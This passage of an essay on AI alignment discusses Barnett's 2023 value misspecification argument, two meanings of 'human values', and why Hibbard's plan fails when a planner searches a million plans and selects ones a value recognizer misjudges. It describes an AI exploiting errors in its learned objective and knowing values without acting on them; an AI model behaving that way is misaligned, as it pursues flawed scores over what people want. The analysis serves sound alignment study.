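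Matthew Barnett made a more careful case for an update in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that specifying what people value is easier than Yudkowsky's institute had thought, not that the institute had expected AI to fail to understand human values. His evidence was GPT-4, which seemed to follow people's directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. Designers can now ask a model whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer. The usual reply is that a system can give good answers to moral questions without acting on them, so designers still have to make it pursue what people value.

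"Human values" is another phrase worth banning here. It can mean what people say they want when asked, which a language model can supply. It can also mean what people would conclude if they knew more and could think for much longer, and nobody has those conclusions to compare a model's answers with. Part of the argument over GPT-4 goes away once each side says which meaning it intends, though they can still disagree about whether a machine that pursued people's present answers would be safe.

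Hibbard's original plan needs more than a recognizer that is usually right, because a second machine would use the recognizer's output as its values. Suppose the recognizer judges 999 situations out of 1,000 correctly. A system that acts as it has learned to, without searching for high scores, might run into one of the recognizer's errors about once in 1,000 situations. But a planner that compares a million plans will find about 1,000 that the recognizer misjudges. If any of these scores higher than the best correctly judged plan, the planner will choose a misjudged one. This is also the main reply to people who cite the realistic faces that image generators produce. The picture that scores highest as a face may look nothing like one, even if the system's typical output can look entirely human.

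In one of these discussions, even a defender of the view that deep learning can acquire good models of human values agreed that Hibbard's plan would not work as written. The defender hoped that a network could learn a reasonable approximation of what people want, even though nobody can write it down, and that designers could then make that approximation the goal of a planning AI. An approximation might be good enough for a system that mostly acts as people do, but a planner would need one that stays accurate for the strangest futures it can find.
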